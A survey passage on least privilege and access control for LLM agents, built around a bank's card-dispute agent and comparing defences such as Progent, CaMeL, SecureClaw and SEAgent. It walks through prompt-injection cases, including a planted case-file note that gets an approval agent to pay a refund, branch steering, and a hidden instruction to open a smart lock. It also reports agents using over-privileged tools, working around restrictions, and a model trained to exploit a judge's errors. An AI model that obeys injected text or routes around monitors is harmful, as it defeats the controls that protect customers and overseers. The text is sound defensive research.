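MiniScope takes the agent's plan as given. Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege begins with the choice of plan, because a plan may need all its permissions and still be more intrusive than the task requires. In their example, an assistant has to write a report from approved records. It can process them locally, or retrieve a broader dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. If both reports would be good enough, the task does not require the wider access, but an optimiser given only the second plan will still grant it because that plan needs it.

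Zhou and Zhang propose looking for a plan π that satisfies two conditions:

- π ∈ Π_q(g): the plan achieves goal *g* with at least quality *q*.
- A(π) ⊆ G: the permissions the plan needs, A(π), all lie within the current grant, G.

When a customer disputes a recent payment, the dispute agent can follow a plan that needs four permissions: to read her recent payments, read her case file, write to her and pay the refund. A plan that also compares her claim with other customers' disputes needs a fifth, which exposes many other people's case files. If the agent submits the second plan, an optimiser will grant all five permissions, and the excess ratio for that plan is 5 ÷ 5 = 1. But the bank's tests showed that the first plan works equally well, so the ratio for the task is 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25.

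If no adequate plan fits within the granted permissions, the system can request a specific extension, offer a more limited result or ask for clarification. The dispute agent could hand over the case. Sometimes the agent has to explore before it knows which plans are possible, so Zhou and Zhang suggest authorising limited exploration first. They also accept that some plans can't be clearly ranked, for instance when one needs sensitive local data and another sends data to an outside company.

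Agents often fail to choose the less intrusive option by themselves. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) introduced ToolPrivBench, a test of whether agents use a powerful tool when a weaker one would do. Parkinson and colleagues report that 6 of 11 agents used a more powerful tool than necessary in more than 30% of its 544 scenarios. Temporary tool failures made the problem worse.

Telling the agent how powerful each tool is helps somewhat. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues ran the same scenarios on eight models. Adding this information to the tool descriptions reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, whereas irrelevant information in the same format did not. Combining the privilege information with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better.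 In the best configuration, the agent completed 51.1% of scenarios without a risky tool, up from 18.8%. It did not do so in almost half the scenarios, so the bank cannot rely on the agent's choice and still needs a limit outside the model.

### Permissions that last for one task

An agent may need a permission but hold it for too long. If the dispute agent can pay refunds for as long as a dispute is open, it can also pay them while it reads the merchant's attachments. A five-minute token issued only for the payment avoids this.

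Checking every call does not ensure least privilege, because an agent whose calls are all permitted may still keep access for weeks after its last legitimate use. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes between authorising individual actions correctly and keeping to least privilege over the whole life of a grant.

MiniScope lets the user allow a permission once, for the current session, or always. It discards session permissions when the session ends, while "always" creates a standing privilege. Permissions that expire sooner lead to more interruptions. In a simulation of three months of Gmail requests, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of them, depending on how cautious they were.

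Microsoft recommends assigning a minimal permanent role and granting further permissions only while a particular task needs them. It warns that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice. Some permanent permissions do little harm, such as reading the bank's published dispute rules.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a more flexible arrangement but have not yet tested it. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others within limits set by its owner. Each loan expires automatically and uses up a budget for as long as it lasts. The agent can see how much of the budget each loan uses, which gives it a reason to return permissions early if its developers have designed it to conserve the budget.

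### What tight grants cost

Tight permissions can stop agents from doing useful work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 12 coding agents on 89 tasks. The strictest policy let agents reach only approved websites and write only to a few folders, and it denied them administrator rights. Under this policy, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and every agent's running cost rose, by 16% to 167%. The agent whose success rate fell least had the largest increase in cost. In 200 runs of a different agent on two of the tasks, the extra cost came almost entirely from building ways around the restrictions.

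Seven tasks were impossible under the policy. Most of the remaining drop in success came from 32 tasks where the policy blocked the standard solution but allowed another. Success on these fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked, success fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, which could be chance.

Davidovich and colleagues applied the same restrictions to every task, so their results show how much useful work general restrictions block. Granting permissions based on the task should block less of it. Conseca's results support this, since its policies allowed 12 of 20 tasks, while a ban on all changes allowed none.

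The bank can estimate how often the agent would fail under the proposed grant by replaying settled disputes before launch. If a replay fails because a permission is missing, the head of card disputes can add the permission, find another way to do the work or send such cases to her team. She should also check how the agent fails. In the coding tests, restricted agents rarely stopped early and more often ran out of time or produced a wrong solution. A dispute agent that reached a wrong decision could send a customer a wrong refusal.

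## Checking each action and controlling where data goes

Once the bank has settled the dispute agent's grant, the enforcement point has to apply it to every tool call. The enforcement point should be ordinary code as far as possible. A language model in its place might refuse 99% of unauthorised requests, but Christodorescu and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit the remaining 1%.

### From tool call to decision

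A tool call goes through four steps:

1. The agent's software sends the call to the enforcement point, which holds the access tokens. The agent cannot reach the bank's services any other way.
2. The enforcement point works out which real customer, account or file the call would affect.
3. It compares the call with the policy and with the current state of the dispute.
4. It lets the call through, refuses it or sends it to a case handler.

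An access check should identify the actual resource an agent requests, because a resource's name can be misleading. For example, an agent might request the file "4471/../4390/reply.pdf". This path starts with the right dispute number, but the two dots mean "go up one folder", so the file belongs to dispute 4390. ZTAC, one of the systems Zhou and Zhang survey, identifies the actual object before applying the policy, then checks that the operation reaches that object.

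A call can also change after someone approves it. If a case handler approves a £250 refund and the agent's software can still alter the account number, the money could go to the wrong account. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) prevents this by tying each approval to one exact request. It writes out the caller, session, recipient and arguments in a fixed format and computes an HMAC code from them, as macaroons do with their restrictions. A separate program, the only one that can reach the outside service, recomputes the code and refuses the request if the code differs or if the approval is too old or already used. In tests, it refused all 25 forged or altered requests and accepted all 4 genuine ones.

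Such checks are fast. Ma and Schmid measured about 15 milliseconds for a simple policy check, compared with 500 to 2,000 milliseconds for a typical language model response.

### A policy for card disputes

The bank's policy could look like this in pseudocode. The enforcement point takes the dispute and the customer from the access token, so the agent cannot choose them.

```
total = refunds paid or reserved on this dispute + this refund

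refuse  any call              if the dispute is closed
allow   look up transactions  if they belong to this customer
allow   read case file        if it belongs to this dispute
allow   send letter           if it goes to this customer
allow   issue refund          if it goes to this customer
                              and total is at most £100
ask     issue refund          if it goes to this customer
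                              and total is over £100
refuse  everything else
```

The enforcement point reads the rules from top to bottom and applies the first that matches. Here are three calls from dispute 4471, in which customer 20318 disputes a £60 payment:

| Call | What the enforcement point finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refund £60 to the account ending 7731 | The account is hers and the total is £60 | Allowed |
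| Look up transactions of customer 20977 | The dispute belongs to customer 20318 | Refused |
| Refund £60 again after a timeout | The first £60 is still reserved, so the total is £120 | A case handler decides |

An agent may keep retrying a call unless it is told that the call has failed. But an error message such as "customer 20977 has no card with that merchant" would reveal the data the refusal was meant to protect. SecureClaw therefore picks its replies from fixed templates, which give a general reason and a safe next step, such as saving a draft and requesting approval. In a sample of 50 tasks under attack, these replies raised the completion rate from 70% to 86% without letting any attack succeed.

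### How Progent writes and changes a policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks tool calls in much the same way. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments. Conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match text against a pattern. Progent applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule covers. A rule can also specify whether Progent responds to a refusal by stopping the agent, asking the user or returning an error message so that the agent tries something else.

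In this language, the bank could allow a refund when the account is the customer's and the amount is at most £100. The conditions cover only the current call, so earlier refunds don't count towards the limit. To keep the total within £100, the bank would have to replace the rule after a £60 refund with one that allows at most £40.

Progent is built for such changes. A language model, called the policy model here, writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. At first, the agent may search only for that email. To complete the list, the agent must summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on the messaging service Slack, so the policy model proposes access to more tools. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the policy model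 proposes allowing messages only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.

The policy model might fall for that instruction and propose permission to send email. To catch this, Progent compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether a logical formula always holds. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

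A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old policy did not. Replacing the £100 limit with £40 passes this test. Permission to send email fails it and needs approval.

The solver cannot distinguish a legitimate expansion from a malicious one. The to-do list and the injected email both lead to requests for more access, so whoever approves the requests has to judge which are legitimate. Shi and colleagues found that only 6% of updates needed approval in their main test, so a person could realistically review them. An organisation can also write fixed rules that take precedence over the generated ones. If the bank's fixed rules forbid refunds above £100, no generated policy can allow them.

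### Progent's results on AgentDojo

That test was AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that simulates an agent with tools for email and files, Slack, travel booking and banking. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals. The attacker plants instructions in material the tools return, such as an email or a web page. Researchers measure how many attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

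In the latest version of their paper, Shi and colleagues report that, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% and had little effect on ordinary tasks. This result assumes a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy. When they kept the first policy throughout, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a careful person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

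They left out two of the attack goals, in which planted text persuades the agent to recommend a different, legitimate hotel. Permission rules cannot prevent this, because the agent is allowed to recommend any hotel. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced successful attacks from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

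AgentDojo has become a weak test of how much protection a defence adds, because recent models resist most of its attacks on their own. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) adapted it for groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of several models with no added defence. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. The paper warns against treating GPT-5.5 as immune, since attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every leading model in large tests. AgentDojo is still useful for measuring how much ordinary work a defence prevents.

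### AC4A: permissions for resources

Progent's rules are attached to individual tools. If the bank has one tool that looks up transactions and another that produces monthly statements, it has to write the same restriction twice and keep both versions up to date. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to the data instead, so one permission applies however the agent reaches the data.

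Each application arranges its resources in a tree. A calendar, for example, has years that contain months, which contain days. A permission pairs an action with a place in the tree, such as reading June 2026, and covers everything below that place. The application supplies a function that translates each call and its arguments into a list of the permissions the call needs. AC4A removes from this list whatever the granted permissions cover, and allows the call only if nothing remains.

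Suppose the dispute agent asks for a customer's payments from 20 October to 10 November:

| Step | Still needed |
|---|---|
| The function translates the call | Read her October payments; read her November payments |
| AC4A applies a grant for October | Read her November payments |
| AC4A applies a grant for November | Nothing, so it allows the call |

Without the November grant, AC4A would refuse the call and show the missing permission to whoever manages the agent's access. Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with a flight-booking agent. With permission to read the user's calendar for June, it could not read July or add an event in June. They present only case studies and don't measure how many attacks AC4A stops or how many tasks it blocks.

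AC4A also works for agents that use a browser. Before the agent receives a page, AC4A hides the parts that the agent has no permission to see. However, any part that nobody has linked to a resource stays visible. If the bank added a panel with the customer's address to a page, the agent could read the address until someone updated the settings.

Sharma and Grossman consider these mappings the main practical weakness. If an application's function reports that a call reads January when it reads up to mid-February, AC4A checks only for permission to read January. AC4A's permissions also cannot include conditions on amounts, such as allowing purchases under $200. The bank could therefore use AC4A's approach to control whose payments the agent reads, but it would need a rule like Progent's for the £100 limit.

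### Fixed rules and model judges

A fixed rule can check facts that code can look up, such as an account number or a total, but not whether a letter is misleading or whether the evidence justifies a refund. A second language model, used as a judge, can assess those questions from the letter and the evidence.

Judges catch attacks that rules miss. Two papers from 2026 about a system called AgentTrust compare the two methods. On a set made up mainly of attacks that depend on intent, the second *AgentTrust* paper (2026) found that fixed rules classified 48.1% of actions correctly, while four model judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. The first *AgentTrust* paper (2026) added a judge that reviewed every action the rules had not blocked. It caught nearly all the dangerous actions but also stopped more harmless ones. The second paper let the judge override the rules only when it was confident,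 which avoided the extra false alarms:

| Method | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only (first paper) | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| Rules, then a judge for everything else (first paper) | 0.3% | 4.8% |
| Rules only (second paper) | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Rules, with a judge only when it is confident (second paper) | 0.9% | 2.1% |

Other judges have done much worse. *PROBE* (2026) compared a judge with human reviewers on 207 possible policy violations by agents. The judge found violations in 77% of the cases and the humans in 20%. The study also trained a model to provoke violations. During training, the judge's reports of unconfirmed changes to data rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed rule verified none of them. The model had apparently learned to trigger the judge's mistakes.

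Judges also make mistakes on rules that have exceptions to their exceptions, which are common in banking. In March 2026 tests for *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 got 10% of one set of such cases wrong. All the errors in the March tests were wrongful rejections, such as denying a valid claim. A more detailed prompt reduced the wrongful rejections from 7 to 4 but caused 20 wrongful approvals. By April, the model's error rate on the original test had fallen to 1.5%.

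That improvement would be a problem for an auditor who wanted to repeat a decision from March. A judge's verdict can also change with the wording of the policy. In an example from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a DeepSeek model reviewed an agent that had republished copyrighted health information. It judged the action safe three times in a row, then unsafe when the researchers reworded the policy without changing its meaning. An auditor who reran the judge only with the original wording would have missed this inconsistency.

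An auditor can rerun a decision made by fixed rules. If the bank keeps the policy version, the call and the state of the dispute at the time, the same code will give the same answer years later. If a model judges the call instead, the bank can keep its verdict and stated reasons, but may be unable to reproduce them once the vendor changes or withdraws the model.

*ToolGuardian* (2026) cautions that a deterministic policy may still be incomplete, and recommends testing every rule and having other people write test cases. Such tests should reveal that the bank's policy above never compares the refund with the disputed amount, so it would allow a £95 refund for a £60 payment every time.

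The bank can use both methods if the judge can only add restrictions to the fixed checks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes that a refusal by the fixed checks should override a judge's approval, "never the reverse". The judge could send a suspicious refund to a case handler, but it could not approve a refund that the rules forbid. An attacker who fooled the judge could then get only what the rules already permit.

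### Permission to read is not permission to send

Suppose the bank gives the dispute agent a tool for sending questions to merchants. The agent is allowed to read the customer's transactions and write to the merchant. If it asks a gym about a £60 payment and includes the customer's full list of payments as background, each call follows the rules, but the gym learns which pharmacy and debt adviser she pays.

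Checks on actions do little to stop agents from leaking data they already have. Ma and Schmid tested agents on 496 attacks designed to extract private data. Without a defence, data leaked in 94.0% of them, whether in the final answer, in messages between agents or in shared memory. With Faramesh, a system that checks actions before they take effect, the rate was still 94.0%, because the agents already had the data.

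Information-flow control attaches labels to data and keeps them attached as the data moves. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, use two labels in their basic examples, "secret" and "untrusted". A value computed from several others receives all their labels:

labels(summary) = labels(payments) ∪ labels(merchant's reply)

| Data | Labels |
|---|---|
| Date and amount of the disputed payment | None |
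| The customer's other payments | Secret |
| The merchant's reply | Untrusted |
| A summary based on all of these | Secret, untrusted |

Each tool has a rule about the labels it accepts. The tool for writing to merchants would reject anything labelled secret, so the agent could ask a merchant about the disputed payment but not send the summary. The refund tool would reject an account number labelled untrusted, since it might come from an attacker.

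Labels must track information that a program reveals indirectly as well as data it copies. Suppose a program starts with a note labelled public that says "her balance is high", and changes it only if the balance is low. If the balance is high, the program never changes the note, so a simple tracking system leaves it public even though it reveals that her balance is high. Garby and colleagues found a leak of this kind in CaMeL, a well-known defence. They built their own system in a language whose rules they proved sound with a computer proof checker.

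SecureClaw keeps private data away from the agent. The agent receives a short summary and a reference number, and the trusted program that carries out approved actions fills in the real data. This reduced leaks from 94.0% to 3.2% in the same tests. The method depends on knowing which fields are private. When Ma and Schmid deliberately left 1% of private fields unmarked, protected values leaked in 3.6% of attacks, and with 20% unmarked they leaked in 17.1%. Marking up to 20% of harmless fields as private caused no leaks and barely affected the agent's work, so a bank that is unsure about a field should protect it.

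### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines information-flow control with two language models. The planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a program for the whole task. It never receives the tools' output. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts the information the program needs. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks each tool call against policies before making it.

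For a card dispute, the planning model might write:

```
payment = look up the disputed payment
reply   = read the merchant's reply
agreed  = ask the quarantined model:
          "Does this reply show that the customer
           agreed to the payment? Yes or no."
```

if agreed is "no":
    refund the payment to the customer
    send her the refund letter
otherwise:
    send her the refusal letter
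```

If the merchant's reply contains an instruction to pay £100 to another account, it may influence the quarantined model's output, but the program has no step that pays another account. The reply can still affect which letter the customer receives. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, in which untrusted data can select an existing path in the program but cannot add a new one. A merchant could therefore win the dispute by lying, or by hiding an instruction for the model to answer "yes".

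The bank also has to decide whether the quarantined model's answer may trigger a refund. The answer comes from untrusted material, so a strict policy would block every refund that depends on it. The bank could accept this one answer as an explicit exception, which Garby and colleagues call an endorsement. Zhou and Zhang point out that even a single word can determine whether confidential data leaves an organisation, so limiting the answer to "yes" or "no" is not enough, and the source must also have the authority to make that decision.

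### CaMeL's security and its cost

Ma and Schmid ran several defences on the same AgentDojo tasks, using the small model GPT-4o-mini:

| Defence | Successful attacks (of 629) | Ordinary tasks completed (of 97) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5% | 70.1% |
| Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 29.9% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed less than half as many ordinary tasks as the undefended agent. The gap is probably smaller with current models, because CaMeL needs a model that can write a correct program before seeing any data. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL in groups of agents on 112 multi-step professional tasks. It lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had to add descriptions of what each tool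 returns, because the planning model cannot look at the results and adjust.

These tests left out CaMeL's policies on where data may go. Garby and colleagues measured their effect on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% of the runs without the policies and 37.5% with them. A strict policy blocks many ordinary tasks because they need untrusted data for a sensitive action, such as paying a friend whose bank details are on a website.

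The separation of planning from data stops most attacks even without these policies. In the runs that Garby and colleagues completed with GPT-5.2 and another model, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without the policies and none of 588 with them. In two of the five, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, so the planning model wrote a program that could call any tool the file named. This gave the attacker control of the tools again.

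Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that always enforces its policies but lets the planning model endorse particular data before the agent reads any data. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75% of the same banking runs, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to make a payment based on a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsements, Randori blocked this attack but completed fewer ordinary tasks.

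CaMeL also adds relatively little processing, because it plans once. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted it to agents that operate a computer through its screen and measured how much text the models processed. The overhead was 1.88 times the undefended agent's amount for CaMeL and 29.6 times for Fides, a similar defence that runs its planning model again at every step. CaMeL's protection does not automatically extend to systems with several agents, because one agent can pass untrusted text to another as an instruction.

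A fixed program is a reasonable choice for the dispute agent because most disputes follow the same steps. The bank's engineers could write it themselves and use a language model only to read the evidence. Being unable to change the plan would be a much bigger problem for an agent that has to investigate unusual fraud.

### How a credential can lose the policy's limits

A bank can write a correct policy and still fail to enforce it. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send summary S to Alice, and the policy records both the content and the recipient. The system then issues a credential that authorises the agent to send mail, without limiting the content or recipient. The mail service checks the credential correctly and delivers a different document to Bob.

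The dispute agent's refund token could fail in the same way. The policy allows a refund of up to £100 on dispute 4471, but the payments system may check only for a general permission to issue refunds. If the agent's software can send the token directly to that system, it could refund £5,000 on any dispute.

Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a condition:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

- P is the approved policy, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects it allows.
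- M(P) is the implementation: the credentials and checks that are supposed to enforce the policy.
- E(M(P)) is everything the implementation would let happen.
- α translates those effects into the policy's terms, for example from an account number to "the customer in dispute 4471".

The implementation must allow only effects that the approved policy allows. Allowing the £5,000 refund breaks this condition even if the agent never attempts it. Blocking something the policy allows prevents useful work but does not let the agent exceed its authority.

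The bank can fix the token by putting the limits into it, as a macaroon does, or by ensuring that only the enforcement point can use it. An auditor can look for this fault by comparing the policy with what the receiving service would accept from each credential. Software can do this comparison if the policy and the tools' effects are written in a simple enough formal language, the translation α never omits a resource, and no action can bypass the checks.

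This requires an accurate description of what each tool does, which Zhou and Zhang call an effect contract. Suppose the bank's letter tool starts sending letters through an outside printing company. The tool's name and arguments stay the same, so the old policy still allows every call, but the printer now receives customers' data. The bank has to update the description and decide again whether the agent's grant covers what the tool now does.

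### What the checks miss

An enforcement point can stop only the actions that pass through it, so it misses any web searches that the model's vendor runs on its own servers. Progent has a similar gap when a company installs it as a proxy that relays calls between a finished agent product and its outside tools, because tools built into the product bypass the proxy. Ma and Schmid regard false assurance as the main risk of a system like theirs, and recommend keeping a list of every interface through which an agent could act on the outside world. The bank should compare that list with the payments system's own log, since a refund logged there without a matching decision from the enforcement point must have bypassed it.

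A policy can also allow harmful actions. Four of the 629 AgentDojo attacks that Ma and Schmid ran against SecureClaw succeeded, all through actions the policy allowed. In three, the attacker chose whom a permitted kind of action would affect, and in the fourth, the agent changed the wrong item. A more precise policy could have stopped these four attacks.

No such policy can stop a customer who forges a receipt and persuades the agent to refund £60 to her own account, because the recipient is correct and the amount is under the limit. Nor can it stop the agent from wrongly refusing a request. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't prevent attacks that affect only an agent's text.

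## Separating duties and requiring human approval

Two agents can do together what neither may do alone, even if the bank gives each a narrow grant and checks every tool call. Suppose the bank adds an approval agent so that case handlers no longer have to sign off refunds above £100. The dispute agent may request a £250 refund but not approve it, and the approval agent may approve refunds but not request them. An auditor who reviewed each grant separately would find nothing wrong.

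Separation of duties means that no single principal may both make and approve a sensitive transaction. The rule comes from accounting and is included in NIST's catalogue of security controls, as Jing notes in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026). It makes fraud harder for people because anyone who requests a false payment needs a willing accomplice to approve it. Agents may not need one. Jing quotes an industry analysis which points out that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

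### How two agents can break the rule

The approval agent bases its decision on the case file, where the dispute agent writes its notes. A customer attaches a document containing a hidden instruction to record that a case handler has already checked her claim. The dispute agent copies this claim of a check into its notes. The approval agent reads the note, which appears to come from inside the bank, and approves the £250. The same attack would work if the agents exchanged messages instead of sharing a file.

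Comparing identities doesn't catch this, because the agent has influenced a separate approver. It would only stop the dispute agent from approving its own request. In *ContextNest* (2026), a system that controls which documents agents may rely on, even a senior reviewer cannot approve a version they wrote. The system enforces this where the document's status changes, not on the reviewer's screen, so faulty software on the reviewer's side cannot bypass it. In *L3M* (2026), a platform for running agents, an agent can issue grants to agents it creates but never to itself. The bank's payments system could likewise refuse any refund whose requester and approver are the same.

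### SEAgent's rules for chains of agents

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats such cases as privilege escalation. It defines an escalation as any action outside the smallest set that a user's request requires, and it counts messages between agents as actions.

In the main demonstration, a user installs a web-search agent from an unknown developer. The agent's hidden instructions tell it to send the smart-lock agent a request to open the front door before each search. The search agent has no access to the lock, but the lock agent carries out the request. An instruction injected into a web page can make a benign search agent send the same request.

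Nobody knows T in advance, so their defence, SEAgent, looks for suspicious routes instead. It keeps a graph of which users, agents, tools and databases have passed information to each other during a request. Developers label each agent as trusted or unverified and each tool by how sensitive it is. Before every tool call, SEAgent compares the graph with policies such as this one, put here in plain words:

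```
goal   deny
path   agent A → anything → tool B
rule   A is unverified, and B is more than
       slightly sensitive
```

The lock agent is trusted, but the path to the lock starts with the unverified search agent, so SEAgent blocks the call. If no policy matches, SEAgent allows the call, which is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults.

Ji and colleagues compared SEAgent with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, a defence that keeps tools apart from each other. They measured attacks on AgentDojo and false alarms on a separate set of harmless tasks:

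| Measure | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| False alarms, tasks with one tool | None possible | 5.26% | 0% |
| False alarms, tasks with two tools | None possible | 18.31% | 0% |
| False alarms, tasks with three or more tools | None possible | 5.88% | 5.13% |

These attacks used injected text against a single agent. For attacks between agents, Ji and colleagues present only case studies like the one with the lock. They also ran multi-agent tasks to measure speed and success, but without labels or policies. The results therefore don't measure how often SEAgent stops attacks between agents or how often it blocks legitimate cooperation.

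The bank would have to adapt the policies. One of them denies any moderately or highly sensitive change that follows unverified outside content. Merchants' replies are outside content, so this policy would block every refund that the dispute agent makes after reading one. The bank could change the goal from "deny" to "ask", which sends the decision to a person. SEAgent then lets that person block the action, allow it once, or always allow this pattern. The last option creates a permanent exception that takes priority over the original policy, so one careless click could switch off the check for every later refund that follows the same route.

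SEAgent also cannot fully trace information that agents pass through a shared document. Its graph has a separate entry for each tool call, so it does not link the call that writes a note to the later call that reads it. If the bank labels the case file as trusted, SEAgent will miss the customer's planted line.

### Least autonomy

In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) starts from shared documents and message channels and examines permissions before any agent runs, to find agents that can influence each other across distant parts of an organisation. He calls the aim "least autonomy" and means it to supplement least privilege.

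The method arranges the organisation's resources in a tree. The distance between two actions, *a* and *b*, is

d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole organisation at depth 0. F reflects how sensitive the resources are. Each has a multiplier between 1 and 2, and F is the larger of the two. Two actions on the same resource have distance 0. With F = 1.75, the bank's distances would be:

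| Smallest unit containing both resources | D | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bank | 0 | 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875 |
| Retail banking division | 1 | 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 |
| Card disputes team | 2 | 1.75 × 1/32 ≈ 0.055 |

Parisel then draws an influence graph. It has an arrow from one agent to another if two conditions hold:

- The agents can meet, because the first can write something that the second can read, or because they can exchange messages.
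- The largest distance between their relevant actions is at least θ, a threshold that the organisation chooses.

For a shared document, the relevant actions are everything the first agent can write and everything the second can read. For a message channel, they are all the actions of both agents, and influence counts in both directions because a reply can also carry an injected instruction.

The dispute agent writes notes in the card disputes team's case file. The approval agent reads those notes and the payments ledger, which belongs to another team in the retail banking division. The farthest relevant pair is therefore 0.21875 apart. With θ = 0.21875, the value Parisel uses in his own example, the graph has an arrow from the dispute agent to the approval agent. Since the approval agent also decides whether the dispute agent's refunds go ahead, the dispute agent can influence its own approver,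 which Parisel's test flags as "decision manipulation".

But if the ledger belonged to the card disputes team, the distance would be only 0.055. The graph would have no arrow and the test would raise no warning, although the dispute agent could mislead its approver just as easily. The bank should therefore check every pair of requester and approver, however close they are. The distance also ignores what an action does, so the distance between reading a record and deleting it is 0.

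The method measures possible exposure. Parisel tested no running agents and presents no evidence of real attacks, and an arrow in the graph does not show that any instruction has ever passed between two agents. The graph is most useful as a list of pairs for someone to review. For the pair in our example, the easiest remedy is to remove the approval agent and let a case handler decide from the original evidence, not the dispute agent's notes.

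### What the approver needs to see

Approvers often see a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the approval request was uninformative. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the file run.

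The request "issue_refund(4471, 250)" has the same fault. The case handler needs to see that the bank would pay £250 to the customer's account ending 7731, how much the customer disputed, and how much the bank has already refunded. The enforcement point should fill in these facts from the bank's records, because the agent's description may be wrong.

The approver also has to judge the agent's reasoning, which is harder to display. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people whether a web agent had answered questions correctly. Participants noticed wrong answers 39% of the time when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The questions differed between displays, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted wrong answers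 often said the agent's process looked reasonable.

The researchers then built a new interface around the list and tested it with another 12 people. The participants found errors faster but were not meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident than before. A better display saves the case handler time, but the bank can't assume that it makes her decisions correct.

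### One action, one grant, one use

Zhou and Zhang define an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or extends the agent's grant. The value of an approval therefore depends on how well it is linked to a particular operation.

Jing built a system that separates the part that proposes an action from the parts that approve it, carry it out and audit it. Its first version tied each approval to the stated intention. In tests, an attacker could get a file approved, swap it for another and have the system run the new one. Jing fixed this by tying the approval to the exact contents of the file. Another version blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse an old approval, which rose to 100% once each approval worked only once.

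SecureClaw similarly ties each approval to an exact request. In SUDP, a design that Zhou and Zhang survey, the user approves a standard description of one operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only the operation that matches the description.

An approval for the £250 refund could contain:

| Field | Example | The approval lapses if |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Refund £250 to the account ending 7731 | Any detail changes |
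| Evidence | Case file as it stood at 10:02 | Someone adds a document |
| Grant | Version 3 of the grant for dispute 4471 | The bank changes or withdraws the grant |
| Approver | A named case handler | She loses the authority to approve |
| Use | Once | The payments system has already used it |
| Expiry | 11:05 | The time passes |

The grant can change while an approved action waits to run. Suppose the case handler approves the refund at 10:05 and the refund joins a queue. At 10:20 the head of card disputes suspects fraud and replaces the grant with one that allows no refunds. If the payments system checks only for a valid approval when it reaches the refund at 10:30, it will still pay. It should check both the approval and the current grant at the moment of payment.

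No single expiry period suits every approval. An hour is reasonable for a refund because the facts of a dispute can change within a day. A shorter period is safer, but the case handler will have to approve more requests twice, and she may read them less carefully the second time.

The approval requirement must also be enforced outside the model. Jing instructed three language models to seek explicit approval before any dangerous operation. They allowed 78% of the dangerous operations anyway, and one model treated the words "please execute this" as approval.

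### How often people catch a bad request

The largest test comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced an automatic check that replaces most approval requests in the company's coding agent. Users had been approving 97% of those requests. That figure alone does not prove they were careless, since most requests were probably harmless.

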